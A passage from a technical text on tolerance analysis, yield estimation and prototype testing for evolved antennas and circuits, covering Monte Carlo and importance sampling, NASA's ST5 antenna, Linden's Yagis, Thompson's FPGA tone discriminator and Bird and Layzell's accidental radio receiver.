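A design can work in two solvers and still be impossible to make reliably, because both simulate its exact dimensions and component values. In practice, a hand-cut wire may come out half a millimetre too long, and a capacitor marked 100 nF may be 97 nF. In a tolerance analysis, the engineer simulates many copies of the finished design, each with different small errors. The fraction that still meet the specification is called the yield.

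### The procedure

The engineer first lists everything that can vary. For a wire antenna, this means the length and radius of each wire, the angle of each bend and the position of the feed. For a circuit, it means the component values and the conditions of use, such as supply voltage, temperature and output load.

Each item needs a distribution. A data sheet usually gives the limits of a component's value but not how the values spread between them. The engineer can find the spread by measuring a batch of parts. Without measurements, the engineer has to assume a distribution and should try more than one.

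Some manufacturing errors occur together. Capacitors from one batch may all be 2% low, and one wrong bend in an antenna displaces every wire beyond it. A 1° error in the bend moves a point 30 mm past it by about 0.5 mm, or 1.5% of a wavelength at 8.47 GHz. Shifting each corner of the antenna independently would not reproduce this, so it is better to vary the lengths and angles that the workshop sets.

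The program then draws a random value for every item, simulates the resulting copy, compares the result with the specification, and repeats. Engineers call this Monte Carlo analysis. For an antenna, every copy should have the same number of segments, so that effects of segmentation aren't mistaken for effects of manufacturing variation. Each copy should also pass the geometric tests described earlier, because a random shift can bring two wires too close together for the solver.

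If k of N copies pass, the estimated yield Y is k/N, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

Y ± 1.96·√[Y(1 − Y)/N]

If 800 of 1,000 copies pass, the yield is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, not errors in the solver or in the assumed distributions.

### A resonant circuit

An inductor L and a capacitor C resonate at the frequency

f = 1 / [2π√(LC)]

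Small errors in the two parts change the frequency by about

δf/f ≈ −½(δL/L + δC/C)

Suppose both parts vary normally, and 5% is three standard deviations. One standard deviation is then 1.67%. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the frequency is

½·√(1.67² + 1.67²) ≈ 1.18%

If the specification allows the frequency to be 1% high or low, the limits are 0.85 standard deviations from the centre, and about 60% of the circuits pass. The solver's result is still correct, since the nominal circuit resonates at exactly the right frequency. To raise the yield to 99%, the engineer would need parts with a tolerance of about 1.6% at three standard deviations.

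The answer depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

| Assumption | Yield |
|---|---|
| Independent normal errors, 5% at three standard deviations | 60% |
| The same, but the nominal frequency is 0.9% too high | 48% |
| The same as the first row, but both parts always have the same percentage error | 45% |
| Independent errors spread evenly between −5% and +5% | 36% |

The second row matters most for evolved circuits. A fitness function that accepts any nominal frequency within 1% of the target gives the off-centre circuit the same score as a centred one, so selection does not favour the circuit with the higher yield.

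### Corners and sensitivities

Corner analysis is an older and simpler alternative. The engineer sets every item to one end of its range, simulates all the combinations and takes the worst result. The resonant circuit has four corners. With both parts 5% high, the frequency is 4.8% low, and with both 5% low, it is 5.3% high, so the circuit fails. But the chance that both parts are at least three standard deviations from nominal in the same direction is less than four in a million. Requiring the circuit to pass at every corner would mean buying far more precise parts than the yield requires. The number of corners doubles with each item, so ten items need 1,024 simulations and twenty need about a million.

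Sensitivity analysis takes one extra simulation per item. The engineer changes each item slightly, notes how much the output moves, and combines the effects as in the calculation above. This works when the output changes in proportion to the error, which is often not the case for an optimised design. The slope at the top of a peak is zero, so every sensitivity is zero, however sharp the peak is. For a resonant circuit with a Q of 100, tuned exactly to its signal, sensitivity analysis predicts no loss from a small tuning error, but an error of 1% reduces the output to 45% of its peak. Evolutionary search climbs towards peaks, so sensitivities can be most misleading for the designs it returns.

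| Method | Simulations for n items | Result for the resonant circuit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 2ⁿ | Fails, with errors of −4.8% to +5.3% | Treats very unlikely combinations as if they were normal |
| Sensitivities | n + 1 | Standard deviation 1.2%, yield about 60% | Misses sharp peaks |
| Monte Carlo | Hundreds or thousands, whatever n is | With 1,000 copies, about 60% ± 3 points | Expensive when failures are rare |

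According to McConaghy and Gielen, chip designers use corners to test both operating conditions and manufacturing variation. For operating conditions, each corner sets values such as temperature and supply voltage, and the designer takes the worst result from SPICE. This is reasonable because a chip must work across its whole temperature range, even if it rarely reaches the extremes. For manufacturing variation, "fast" and "slow" corners set each type of transistor to the three-standard-deviation extremes of its speed. McConaghy and Gielen consider these corners suitable only for digital circuits, because the fastest and slowest transistors do not necessarily give the highest and lowest values of an analog property such as gain.

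They also distinguish variation between chips, typically 10 to 20%, from mismatch between parts of the same chip, typically 1 to 2%. Human designers exploit the difference by making a circuit's behaviour depend on ratios between components. For example, if two equal resistors divide a voltage in half and both are 15% high, the output does not change. Suppose the standard deviations are 15% between chips and 1.5% within a chip. Drawing each resistor independently from the wider distribution gives a spread of 10.6% in the output. Giving both the same chip-wide error and adding a small mismatch to each gives about 1.1%. Treating the errors as independent could therefore lead an engineer to reject a good circuit, but sampling only the mismatch would pass a circuit that depends on the absolute value of one resistor. A search that scores only nominal values could easily produce such a circuit,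 because its scores don't reward the use of ratios.

### How many copies to simulate

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N copies is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is about 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 copies can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is 3/N, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 copies without a failure. Three failures in 300 raise the limit to about 2.6%. The confidence formula given earlier is unreliable with so few failures, and with none it gives an interval of zero width.

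*Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the error of a Monte Carlo estimate falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026) states that a relative error of 3% requires more than 1,000 samples per corner, which means over 25,000 SPICE runs for a circuit with 25 corners of voltage and temperature. The figure of 1,000 samples fits a yield of around one half. Measuring a failure rate of 1% with the same relative error would take about 110,000 samples per corner.

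These numbers are manageable for one finished design but not for every candidate in a long search. In 2005, McConaghy and Gielen estimated how long it would take to evolve a circuit if each candidate were simulated at 8 corners, with 10 Monte Carlo samples per corner and one minute per simulation. Without layout parasitics, one circuit would take 80 minutes, and 100 million candidates on 1,000 computers would take about 15 years. They give 152 years, which matches their inputs only if including layout parasitics makes each simulation take ten times longer. They assumed 1 GHz processors, but argued that faster computers would help less than expected because newer chips also need more detailed simulation.

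### Rare failures

A memory chip may contain a million identical cells. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, only about 37% of chips will have no bad cells, so designers have to measure extremely small failure rates. Much current research on yield estimation deals with this problem.

The main technique is importance sampling. The program draws its samples from a region where failures are common, then weights each failure by how likely that sample was under the real distribution:

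failure rate ≈ (1/N)·Σ [p(x)/q(x)], summed over the samples that fail

Here p is the real distribution and q is the one the program samples from. Suppose a circuit fails when one normally distributed quantity is more than four standard deviations high, which happens about 32 times in a million. Ordinary Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million samples to measure this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the program centres its samples on the failure boundary instead, about half of them fail, and roughly 450 samples give the same precision.

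The method can be badly wrong if the circuit has a second way to fail. If this circuit also fails at four standard deviations below the mean, samples centred on the high side will almost never reach the low side, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The resonant circuit has two ways to fail, because its frequency can be too high or too low.

*OpenYield* (2025) provides an open set of memory circuits for comparing such methods. Its improved version of ordinary Monte Carlo needs three to five times fewer samples without introducing bias. A method that moves the samples to the most probable failure point runs 100 times faster when one kind of failure dominates, and an adaptive method can find several kinds. *HOLMES* (2026) reports tests on OpenYield with 108 to 1,152 varying parameters, each with a standard deviation of 5%. The researchers compared their method with eight kinds of importance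 sampling and enlarged the sampling budget when an estimate did not converge. They treated all the parameters as independent, so the tests leave out shifts that affect a whole chip.

Most evolved antennas and small circuits don't need a failure rate measured in parts per million. A team building six antennas, for example, can simulate a few hundred ordinary samples to find out whether the design is fragile.

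### The ST5 antenna

The search that produced the first antenna evolved for ST5, which had four branching arms, included simulated manufacturing variation. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) explain that the program simulated each candidate several times in NEC-4, making small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii but not the wire lengths. It used the worst score as the candidate's fitness. They do not give the number of simulations or the size of the changes.

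The random changes allowed for manufacturing errors. The fitness function also included a margin for solver error, as the TDRS-C search did. The required gain was 0 dBic, but the search aimed for 0.5 dBic, which is 12% more power.

The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to include in every simulation, so the search placed each antenna on an infinite metal plane. As a third precaution, the team re-simulated the finished designs on a finite plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top, since the size of the plate can change the radiation pattern.

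Finally, the team built the best antenna, ST5-3-10, and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues describe the antenna as fully compliant with the requirements, but also report that its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attribute this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would meet the limits once properly matched.

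That explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no repeat measurement to confirm it. It also says that simulations suggested small changes to the feed point would remove the need for a matching line, so the antenna itself may have contributed to the mismatch. The practical loss was probably small. For example, a VSWR of 1.3 instead of the 1.2 allowed for transmitting would raise the reflected power from 0.8% to 1.7%.

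Lohn and colleagues also call the antenna slightly difficult to manufacture without machines to form and solder the wires. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit and the team had to evolve a new antenna, the team prohibited branches because, according to Linden and colleagues, branching antennas were difficult to fabricate to the required precision. Scoring candidates by their worst result had favoured antennas that could withstand errors of an assumed size, but the workshop's actual errors could still be larger. In the new search, the team also set its gain targets 2 dB above the required minimum instead of 0.5 dB. The description of the new search does not mention random changes to the dimensions.

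It is impossible to tell how much the random changes contributed to the first antenna's success. Lohn and colleagues say that antennas evolved with these changes tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, but they give no figures. Their second algorithm, which produced an unbranched antenna that they also built, is not a fair comparison because it used a different encoding, a smaller population and a gain target of 3 dBic, and left VSWR out of the fitness. The team wanted an antenna that met the requirements, so they did not try to compare the algorithms or collect statistics from repeated runs. The paper also reports no candidate that the random changes eliminated, so it documents careful precautions but does not show that the added variation caught an exploit.

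### The worst of five

Scoring a candidate by its worst result often misses a serious weakness when there are only a few samples. If a design fails in 10% of copies, the chance that five random copies all pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An engineer needs 29 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if the design fails in only 1% of copies.

Lohn and colleagues call the worst score a conservative estimate of how the built antenna will perform. It is more conservative than the nominal score, but the built antenna can still perform worse. Whatever the distribution, a sixth copy has a one-in-six chance of scoring worse than the first five, because each of the six is equally likely to be the worst.

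Selection makes small samples more misleading. In a population of 200 designs that each fail in 10% of copies, about 118 will show no failure in five samples. The search cannot distinguish these from designs that never fail, so it may choose one of them for its better nominal performance. If the program keeps a parent's old score, a lucky result lasts as long as the parent does. If it simulates five new copies each generation, the chance that such a design passes ten generations in a row falls to about 0.5%. Even then, the winner needs a separate analysis with fresh samples, because it won partly through luck with the earlier ones.

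### Filters evolved to withstand variation

Li, Zou and Hu (2018), in *A Novel Evolutionary Algorithm for Designing Robust Analog Filters*, compared several ways of including component variation in the search. They evolved lowpass and highpass filters from resistors, capacitors and inductors, and scored each by how far its response deviated from the target at 101 frequencies. One version of their genetic programming system used nominal component values. A second simulated ten randomly altered copies of each filter and added up the deviations, and a third simulated one altered copy. A fourth method evolved a filter with nominal values, then used a genetic algorithm to adjust those values for robustness, scoring each candidate on ten altered copies.

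Each of the three robust methods was allowed a million simulations. The nominal version was allowed 500,000 because it always stopped improving before reaching that limit. The researchers ran each method 15 times for each type of filter and tested the results with 10,000 new random copies at each of five levels of variation.

For the lowpass filters, scoring one altered copy of each candidate gave the smallest average deviation at every level, while scoring ten gave the least variation between copies. Li, Zou and Hu attribute this to a trade-off between the number of candidates tried and the accuracy of each score. The search could try a million candidates with one simulation each, but only 100,000 with ten.

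Adjusting the component values of a finished lowpass filter gave the worst results on both measures, worse even than ignoring variation. The researchers suggest that the search went wrong because ten samples gave a poor estimate of robustness, but they did not test this explanation. The final test used 10,000 copies, so it could expose a filter that had done well only on its ten samples.

The robust methods did less well on highpass filters. The best filter evolved with nominal values had a smaller average deviation than the best from either robust version of genetic programming when the variation was below 30%, including the 20% level used during evolution. Adjusting the component values made the highpass filters more consistent but less accurate. In one example, it cut the standard deviation of the total deviation from 7.21 to 1.15 but increased the average deviation.

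The experiment is useful because it had repeated runs and an independent set of test samples, but it has weaknesses. The paper prints identical confidence intervals for some lowpass and highpass comparisons, which looks like a copying error. The experiment varied each component independently with a standard deviation of 20%, which is 12 times that of the 5% parts in the resonant circuit example. McConaghy and Gielen had already criticised earlier work by Hu and a colleague because its model of random variation was unsuitable for chips. The same simulator scored the filters during and after evolution, so the tests show that the filters are robust in simulation but not whether they would be in hardware.

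In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* (2009), Kim, Wong and Lipson evolved lowpass filters to withstand damage instead of ordinary variation. They simulated a partial short circuit by adding a resistor in parallel with a component, and a partial disconnection by adding one in series. The program damaged each component in turn and scored the circuit by its worst result. To save time, it tested only one or two levels of damage and stopped testing any candidate that had already scored too low to survive. The search still took two or three times as many simulations as an ordinary one.

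Over five runs, the best choice of damage levels raised the average score for resistance to short circuits from 1.63 to 3.11. For disconnections, the score rose only from 1.14 to 1.23, a small change compared with the standard deviation of 0.37 between runs. One choice of damage level reduced the score to 0.71, below that of circuits evolved without any damage, so testing a few badly chosen variations can be worse than testing none.

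Kim, Wong and Lipson also evolved circuits to be fragile, so that any tampering would spoil their performance. To build them, they replaced each evolved component value with the nearest standard one, a change of up to roughly 10%. This changed how both circuits performed and which component in each was least sensitive. Filters evolved to withstand damage tolerated the same rounding and behaved much as they had in SPICE simulations. A search that scores circuits only at their nominal values can produce fragile ones by accident. Kim and colleagues left ordinary manufacturing tolerances and yield to future work.

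### Errors that variation exposes and errors it leaves

Tolerance analysis is mainly a test for fragile designs, but it can also expose a solver error that occurs only in a very narrow range of dimensions. Suppose NEC gives an antenna a false 10 dB of gain when one bend is within 0.1° of a certain angle, and the workshop's bends have a standard deviation of 1°. About 8% of the simulated copies will have the false gain, so averaging over many copies reduces it to 0.8 dB. If the search scores each candidate by the worst of five copies, the false gain raises the score only when all five fall in the narrow range, which happens about three times in a million. Scoring a single altered copy protects much less, because the candidate still receives the full 10 dB about one time in twelve.

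A sharp fall in performance can mean that the original result was either a solver error or a real but delicate effect. Either is a reason to reject the design. An engineer who wants to repair it instead can use a finer mesh or a second solver to help determine the cause.

The simulated errors need to be about as large as the real ones. Errors that are too small fail to remove fragile designs, while errors that are too large remove good designs that the workshop could have made. Li, Zou and Hu describe a similar result from Nick Jakobi's work on evolved robot controllers. The closer the simulated noise was to the real noise, the more closely the real robots behaved like the simulated ones.

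Tolerance analysis does not detect a simulator error that affects all the neighbouring designs. In Cebik's dipole model, NEC's power imbalance added about 1.1 dB of false gain when the second wire was 2 inches away and about 0.3 dB when it was 4 inches away. Moving the wire by a few hundredths of an inch, as a workshop might, would leave almost all of the false gain. The two crossing wires described earlier overlap by 0.14 mm. If their spacing varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, they still touch in 99.7% of copies, but NEC-2 models them as separate, so the analysis could report a yield near 100% for an antenna that almost never works.

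Tolerance analysis also usually fails to catch designs that exploit limits missing from the simulator. For instance, changing the evolved inverter's resistors by 5% would still leave the current into its transistor's base far above normal. The analysis also doesn't vary anything the model leaves out. If every simulated copy stands on an infinite metal plane, the results cannot show the effects of a real plane's edges.

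## Building and measuring prototypes

A prototype includes all the physics a solver may leave out, but it is slow and expensive to make, so engineers usually build only a few finished designs. What they learn depends largely on how they prepare the test.

### The procedure

The engineer first writes down what the measurement should show, because any result can look reasonable without a firm prediction. This usually takes new simulations. For example, Linden's search for one antenna scored its pattern in only three vertical slices at a single frequency. Before building the winner, he computed its pattern at 10° intervals around the vertical axis and at frequencies from 1,400 to 1,800 MHz. The prediction should also use the base plate and position planned for the test.

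Building at least two copies helps separate design faults from workmanship faults. If the copies agree with each other but not with the prediction, the fault probably lies in the model or the test equipment. If they differ from each other by more than the measurement error, workshop variation is at least part of the cause.

The engineer then measures each copy's dimensions and simulates the antenna as built. One of Linden's antennas, made of six wires joined end to end, worked best at 1,550 MHz instead of 1,600 MHz. He attributed the shift to inaccurate construction. Building the antenna about 3% too large, or nearly 3 mm too tall for a height of 87 mm, would cause the same shift. He could have tested his explanation by measuring the antenna with a ruler and simulating it again with those measurements.

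The measurements should cover the quantities that the fitness function used. Relative gain, which compares directions with one another, is much easier to measure than absolute gain, which requires a calibrated transmitter and a correction for mismatch. Linden measured only relative gain for the antennas he evolved for even coverage. This suited the crooked-wire antennas, whose fitness function penalised differences from the average gain and depended little on the average itself. But relative measurements can't reveal an error that raises the computed gain equally in every direction.

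Every result needs an uncertainty. Suppose an antenna must reach 10 dBi and measures 10.2 dBi, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 dB. Ignoring any other evidence about the antenna, there is about a one-in-five chance that its true gain is below 10 dBi.

It also helps to build a conventional antenna of the same type and measure it with the same equipment. Errors in the reference equipment then affect both antennas equally. The conventional antenna has not been through selection, like the random antennas used earlier to compare two solvers. If it falls short of its prediction by as much as the evolved antenna does, selection is unlikely to have caused the evolved antenna's shortfall.

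Measuring equipment can change what it measures. An ordinary oscilloscope probe might add 10 picofarads to the 318 MHz amplifier stage described earlier, 200 times the capacitance already there, which would cut the bandwidth to 1.6 MHz. The engineer would have to include the probe in the simulation before comparing simulated and measured results. When a prototype and its prediction disagree, simulating the whole test set-up is often the quickest way to find out why.

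### A crooked wire on a finite plate

Linden's crooked-wire antenna shows how to trace such a disagreement. He used a genetic algorithm to design an antenna from straight wires joined end to end inside a cube half a wavelength across, or about 9.4 cm at 1,600 MHz. It was meant to receive circularly polarised waves equally well from every direction more than 10° above the horizon. An early run produced a design with seven wires pointing in apparently haphazard directions.

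NEC-2 simulated this antenna on an infinite, perfectly conducting plane and predicted that its gain would vary by less than 4 dB. When Linden measured it on a metal sheet 1.2 m square in an anechoic chamber, the variation was about 6 dB. In one vertical slice, the predicted variation was about 1 dB and the measured variation was about 5 dB.

The measured gain rippled up and down as the angle changed, and it fell away near the horizon. Linden attributed both effects to the edges of the sheet. A wave that reaches an edge radiates again from there, and it strengthens the direct wave in some directions and weakens it in others. If its amplitude is a fraction r of the direct wave's, the difference between the peaks and the valleys is

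ripple = 20·log₁₀[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] dB

An interfering wave with 0.23 times the direct wave's amplitude (r = 0.23) has only about 5% of the direct wave's power, but it causes a ripple of about 4 dB.

The spacing of the ripples can also help identify their source. For an antenna at a distance d from the nearest edge, the wave from that edge travels further than the direct wave by d·(1 − sin θ), where θ is the angle from the vertical. This extra distance shrinks from d at the vertical to zero at the horizon, so the pattern goes through about d/λ ripples, where λ is the wavelength. Here d is 0.6 m and λ is 0.187 m, which gives about three ripples. A sheet twice as wide should give about six, whereas the number of ripples caused by a fault in the antenna itself would not depend on the size of the sheet.

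Linden tested his explanation by simulating the antenna on a finite sheet. The simulated peaks and valleys then appeared at nearly the same angles as the measured ones, although the simulated ripples were larger. He attributed the remaining difference to approximations in modelling the test conditions.

This result shows that idealised surroundings were the main cause of the disagreement. It is also good evidence that NEC-2 modelled the wires correctly, because an error there would probably have remained after the sheet changed. The evidence covers only the shape of the pattern, since the test did not measure absolute gain.

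The edges of a finite ground plane add ripples to the pattern of almost any antenna with wide coverage, evolved or not, so the disagreement does not show that the search exploited the infinite plane. An antenna mounted on a much larger sheet might come closer to the original prediction.

The search used the infinite plane to save computing time. NEC-2 represents a perfect infinite plane by adding a mirror image of the antenna, which creates no new unknown currents. With a finite sheet, the solver must also find the currents in the sheet. Linden's appendix advises modelling such a sheet as a grid of wires no more than a tenth of a wavelength apart. A sheet 1.2 m square at 1,600 MHz would then need about 8,300 segments, and the time to solve the equations grows roughly as the cube of the number of segments.

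In Linden's tests, a simulation took a few seconds with the infinite plane and more than 24 hours with an accurate finite one. His tuned algorithm needed about 3,750 simulations per run. A run would have taken more than ten years at 24 hours per simulation, compared with about three hours at three seconds per simulation. Simulating only the winning design with the finite plane adds about a day, and doing so before the chamber test would have predicted the ripples.

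### Predictions that held up better

Linden also built a loaded monopole, a short vertical wire that carries a folded, lopsided horizontal element. The aim was again even coverage of the sky, this time for total power regardless of polarisation. In the NEC-2 simulation, the gain varied by less than 1.25 dB at 1,600 MHz. Measured on the same size of metal sheet, it varied by less than 4 dB over nearly the whole hemisphere. The measured patterns resembled the computed ones, apart from ripples and a loss of signal near the horizon. Between 1,400 and 1,800 MHz, the maximum variation was about 6 dB in both simulation and measurement, with the lowest angles left out of the measurements.

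The agreement is encouraging because the workshop built the antenna only to within about 1 mm, and its shortest dimension was 2.4 mm. When Linden simulated 65,536 versions of the antenna, he found that this dimension had little effect on its own. The prototype is consistent with that finding, but he did not report measuring a second copy.

His high-gain Yagi is the strongest test of whether selection had exploited NEC-2, because he also built a conventional Yagi of the same length. Both were designed for 432 MHz and would have been about 3.6 m long at full size. He built quarter-scale models and tested them at about 1,728 MHz, since shrinking an antenna and its wavelength by the same factor leaves its pattern almost unchanged. The models were accurate to about 0.5 mm, equivalent to 2 mm at full size.

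The measurement had two main sources of error. The known gain of the reference antenna, a metal horn, had a standard deviation of 0.17 dB, and reflections from the ground caused fluctuations of about 0.3 dB. Linden put the uncertainty at about 0.5 dB for absolute gain and 0.3 dB for the difference between the two Yagis, because both used the same horn. He also had to correct for power reflected at the feed:

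loss = −10·log₁₀{1 − [(VSWR − 1) / (VSWR + 1)]²} dB

The evolved Yagi's VSWR was between 2.5 and 3 over most of the band, which meant a mismatch loss of 0.9 to 1.2 dB. That is more than the advantage the test was meant to detect. He used a tuner to reduce the mismatch at three frequencies near the peak gain.

| Yagi | Computed gain at 432 MHz | Measured gain of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17.0 dBi | Slightly below 16.2 dBi |
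| Evolved | 17.6 dBi | 17.0 dBi |

Both antennas fell short of their predictions, the conventional one by slightly more. The evolved Yagi's advantage was predicted to be 0.6 dB and measured at just over 0.8 dB, a difference within the uncertainty. The measurements therefore show no sign that the search favoured a design that benefited from an error in NEC-2.

Linden attributed the shared shortfall to the reference horn. A 0.6 dB error in the horn's gain would be about 3.5 standard deviations, so the horn alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Ground reflections and losses in the copper rods or the plastic pipe that held them may also have contributed.

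Another of Linden's Yagis was a feed for the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, where interference from nearby radio and television towers was severe. Its sidelobes, the weaker beams outside the main one, had to be at least 25 dB below the main beam. The search used a simple metal rod as the reflector. Linden then replaced the rod with the telescope's real 1.17 m ground plane and simulated the antenna again before building it. In the new simulation, the antenna met the sidelobe goal from 223 to 243 MHz, the most important part of the band.

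He tested a one-sixth-scale model at 13 frequencies in that range, in one of the two planes he had simulated. Its sidelobes were 23 to 28 dB below the main beam and missed the 25 dB goal at five frequencies. Reflections at the test site could explain a miss of 2 dB, because a stray wave strong enough to change the main beam's reading by 0.3 dB is only about 4 dB weaker than a sidelobe at the 25 dB limit.

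### Failures that stay in the laboratory

These comparisons come from antennas that an engineer chose to build and then chose to describe, and both choices tend to make evolved designs look more reliable. Engineers have good reason not to spend workshop time on a design they distrust, so they are less likely to build designs that would fail. Linden, for example, distrusted the computed gains of his two tangled tree antennas and reported no prototype, though these would have been the most informative antennas to measure.

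A failed prototype is also less likely to reach print. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers often treat the surprises of evolutionary search as obstacles. They fix the bug or change the experiment, and share the story mainly in conversation. Lehman and colleagues were describing evolutionary computing in general, and nobody has counted the unpublished antenna and circuit prototypes. To see how large the effect could be, suppose engineers build 100 evolved designs and 60 work. If they publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will see 48 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 86% instead of 60%.

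The wording of published results can overstate how well an antenna performed when measured. The abstract of Linden's thesis gives the crooked-wire antenna's variation as less than 4 dB and adds that "Measurements verify the results", but the measured variation was about 6 dB. Linden explains the difference properly in a later chapter. The report on the first ST5 antenna likewise calls it fully compliant despite its slightly high VSWR. Comparing the predicted and measured figures is therefore a better way to judge how far to trust a solver than relying on words such as "verified".

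### A circuit that depended on its chip

Evolving a design directly on hardware avoids solver errors, but the design may then work only on that hardware. The search can exploit any property of the test hardware that raises the score, including properties that no other copy shares.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known case. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconnect by loading new settings. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 0 V for one and 5 V for the other. The search could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, without the clock or timing capacitor that would have made the task easy. A signal passes through each cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to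 time.

A genetic algorithm evolved 50 strings of 1,800 bits, each of which configured the whole corner of the chip. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and compared the average output voltages for the two tones. Each test took five seconds, and the experiment ran for two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope.

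Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to find which cells mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though its output was not connected to anything. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Digital design rules exist largely to make these effects irrelevant, but his search did not have to follow them.

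Thompson tested how much the circuit's performance depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C (± 5 °C), and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. He warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The fitness of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the search had produced a perfect circuit for the new corner. When he moved that population back to the original corner, its best circuit lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly. The 1996 paper reports only this partial loss within one chip, although people often retell the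 experiment as a circuit that failed completely on any other chip. Later tests on a second chip of the same type also found degraded performance.

This dependence matters less if the manufacturer can adapt every chip separately. At five seconds per test, 100 generations of 50 circuits take about seven hours per chip. That might be acceptable for a scientific instrument but not for a mass-produced part, and the adaptation would not keep the circuit working when the temperature changed.

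### An oscillator that received radio signals

Some evolved circuits have depended on equipment outside the circuit. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell report an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without capacitors. A computer connected the transistors through a board of electronic switches and measured each circuit's output directly.

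A network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance, so early candidates would all have scored zero for frequency. The fitness function therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if that signal was only noise. For candidates with a frequency above 60 Hz, it added a reward for getting close to 25 kHz and staying there. It calculated this reward from 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

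Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. They fed the circuit through an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could affect it.

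The evidence for this is good but indirect. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate responded when someone moved a hand near them, which confirms that they were extremely sensitive to electric fields. The paper does not report what happened with the computers switched off, which would have been a more direct test.

Even the successful oscillators depended on details that nobody had specified. When the researchers replaced the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical parts, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulated circuit that included the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate, so the researchers could not fully explain how the circuits worked.

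Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit relied on electric charge left by a particular switching sequence. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope, because current flowed to ground through it. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope confirmed the cause.

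### Other chips, temperatures and rooms

These cases show why an engineer should test a hardware-evolved circuit on other chips, at other temperatures and in other rooms. More generally, the engineer should change everything that stayed the same during evolution and is not part of the specification, including the power supply, the measuring instruments, and the order in which the computer loads the settings. The test should also run for much longer than the fitness evaluation. A few seconds of observation would have exposed the unstable frequency of the radio-receiving circuits, but the fitness evaluation covered only 2 milliseconds.

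Changing one thing at a time shows what the circuit depends on. If the output fails in a different room, the engineer can return to the original room and switch off nearby equipment item by item. Testing the circuit inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves helps show whether it picks up a signal through the air or through the mains.

The search itself can also include variation in chips and operating conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He warned that this approach might still fail, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions. Bird and Layzell compare this to biology, where organisms in stable environments tend to be specialists and generalists appear only where conditions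 vary.

The range of conditions in which to test a prototype depends on where the circuit will be used. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, list tolerance of temperature and radiation among the key requirements for future NASA missions. A circuit evolved for a spacecraft could work under ordinary laboratory conditions and still fail in flight.

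The same precautions apply to prototypes of designs evolved in a simulator. These designs could not have evolved to rely on the laboratory, but their test results can still depend on it. A metal bench near an antenna may improve its radiation pattern, and a connected oscilloscope may stabilise a circuit that would otherwise oscillate.

### What one working copy leaves open

A successful prototype shows that at least one copy can work, but provides little evidence about yield. By the same calculation as for simulated copies, if every randomly chosen copy passes, the lowest yield consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 5% for one copy, 37% for three and 74% for ten. Ten working prototypes could therefore come from a production line that rejects a quarter of its output. A careful technician may also build better prototypes than the production line can, in which case even these limits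 are too optimistic.

Measurements also provide little information about conditions outside the test. NEC-2 predicts that the gain of Linden's evolved Yagi falls from 17.6 dBi at 432 MHz to 6.4 dBi at 440 MHz. Testing a prototype only at its design frequency would not reveal this drop. Linden measured a wider band and found that the gain started to drop sharply, but his measurements ended at the equivalent of about 438 MHz.

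When a prototype fails, the measurement alone rarely identifies the cause. If an evolved antenna has 3 dB less gain than predicted, it might have a bad solder joint or a wire of the wrong length, or the solver might have overestimated the gain. To tell these apart, the engineer can build another copy, simulate the dimensions as built, or run the design in a second solver. It makes sense to check the solder joints first, because a bad joint takes minutes to find and a solver error may take weeks.

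## Using checks during the search and keeping some back

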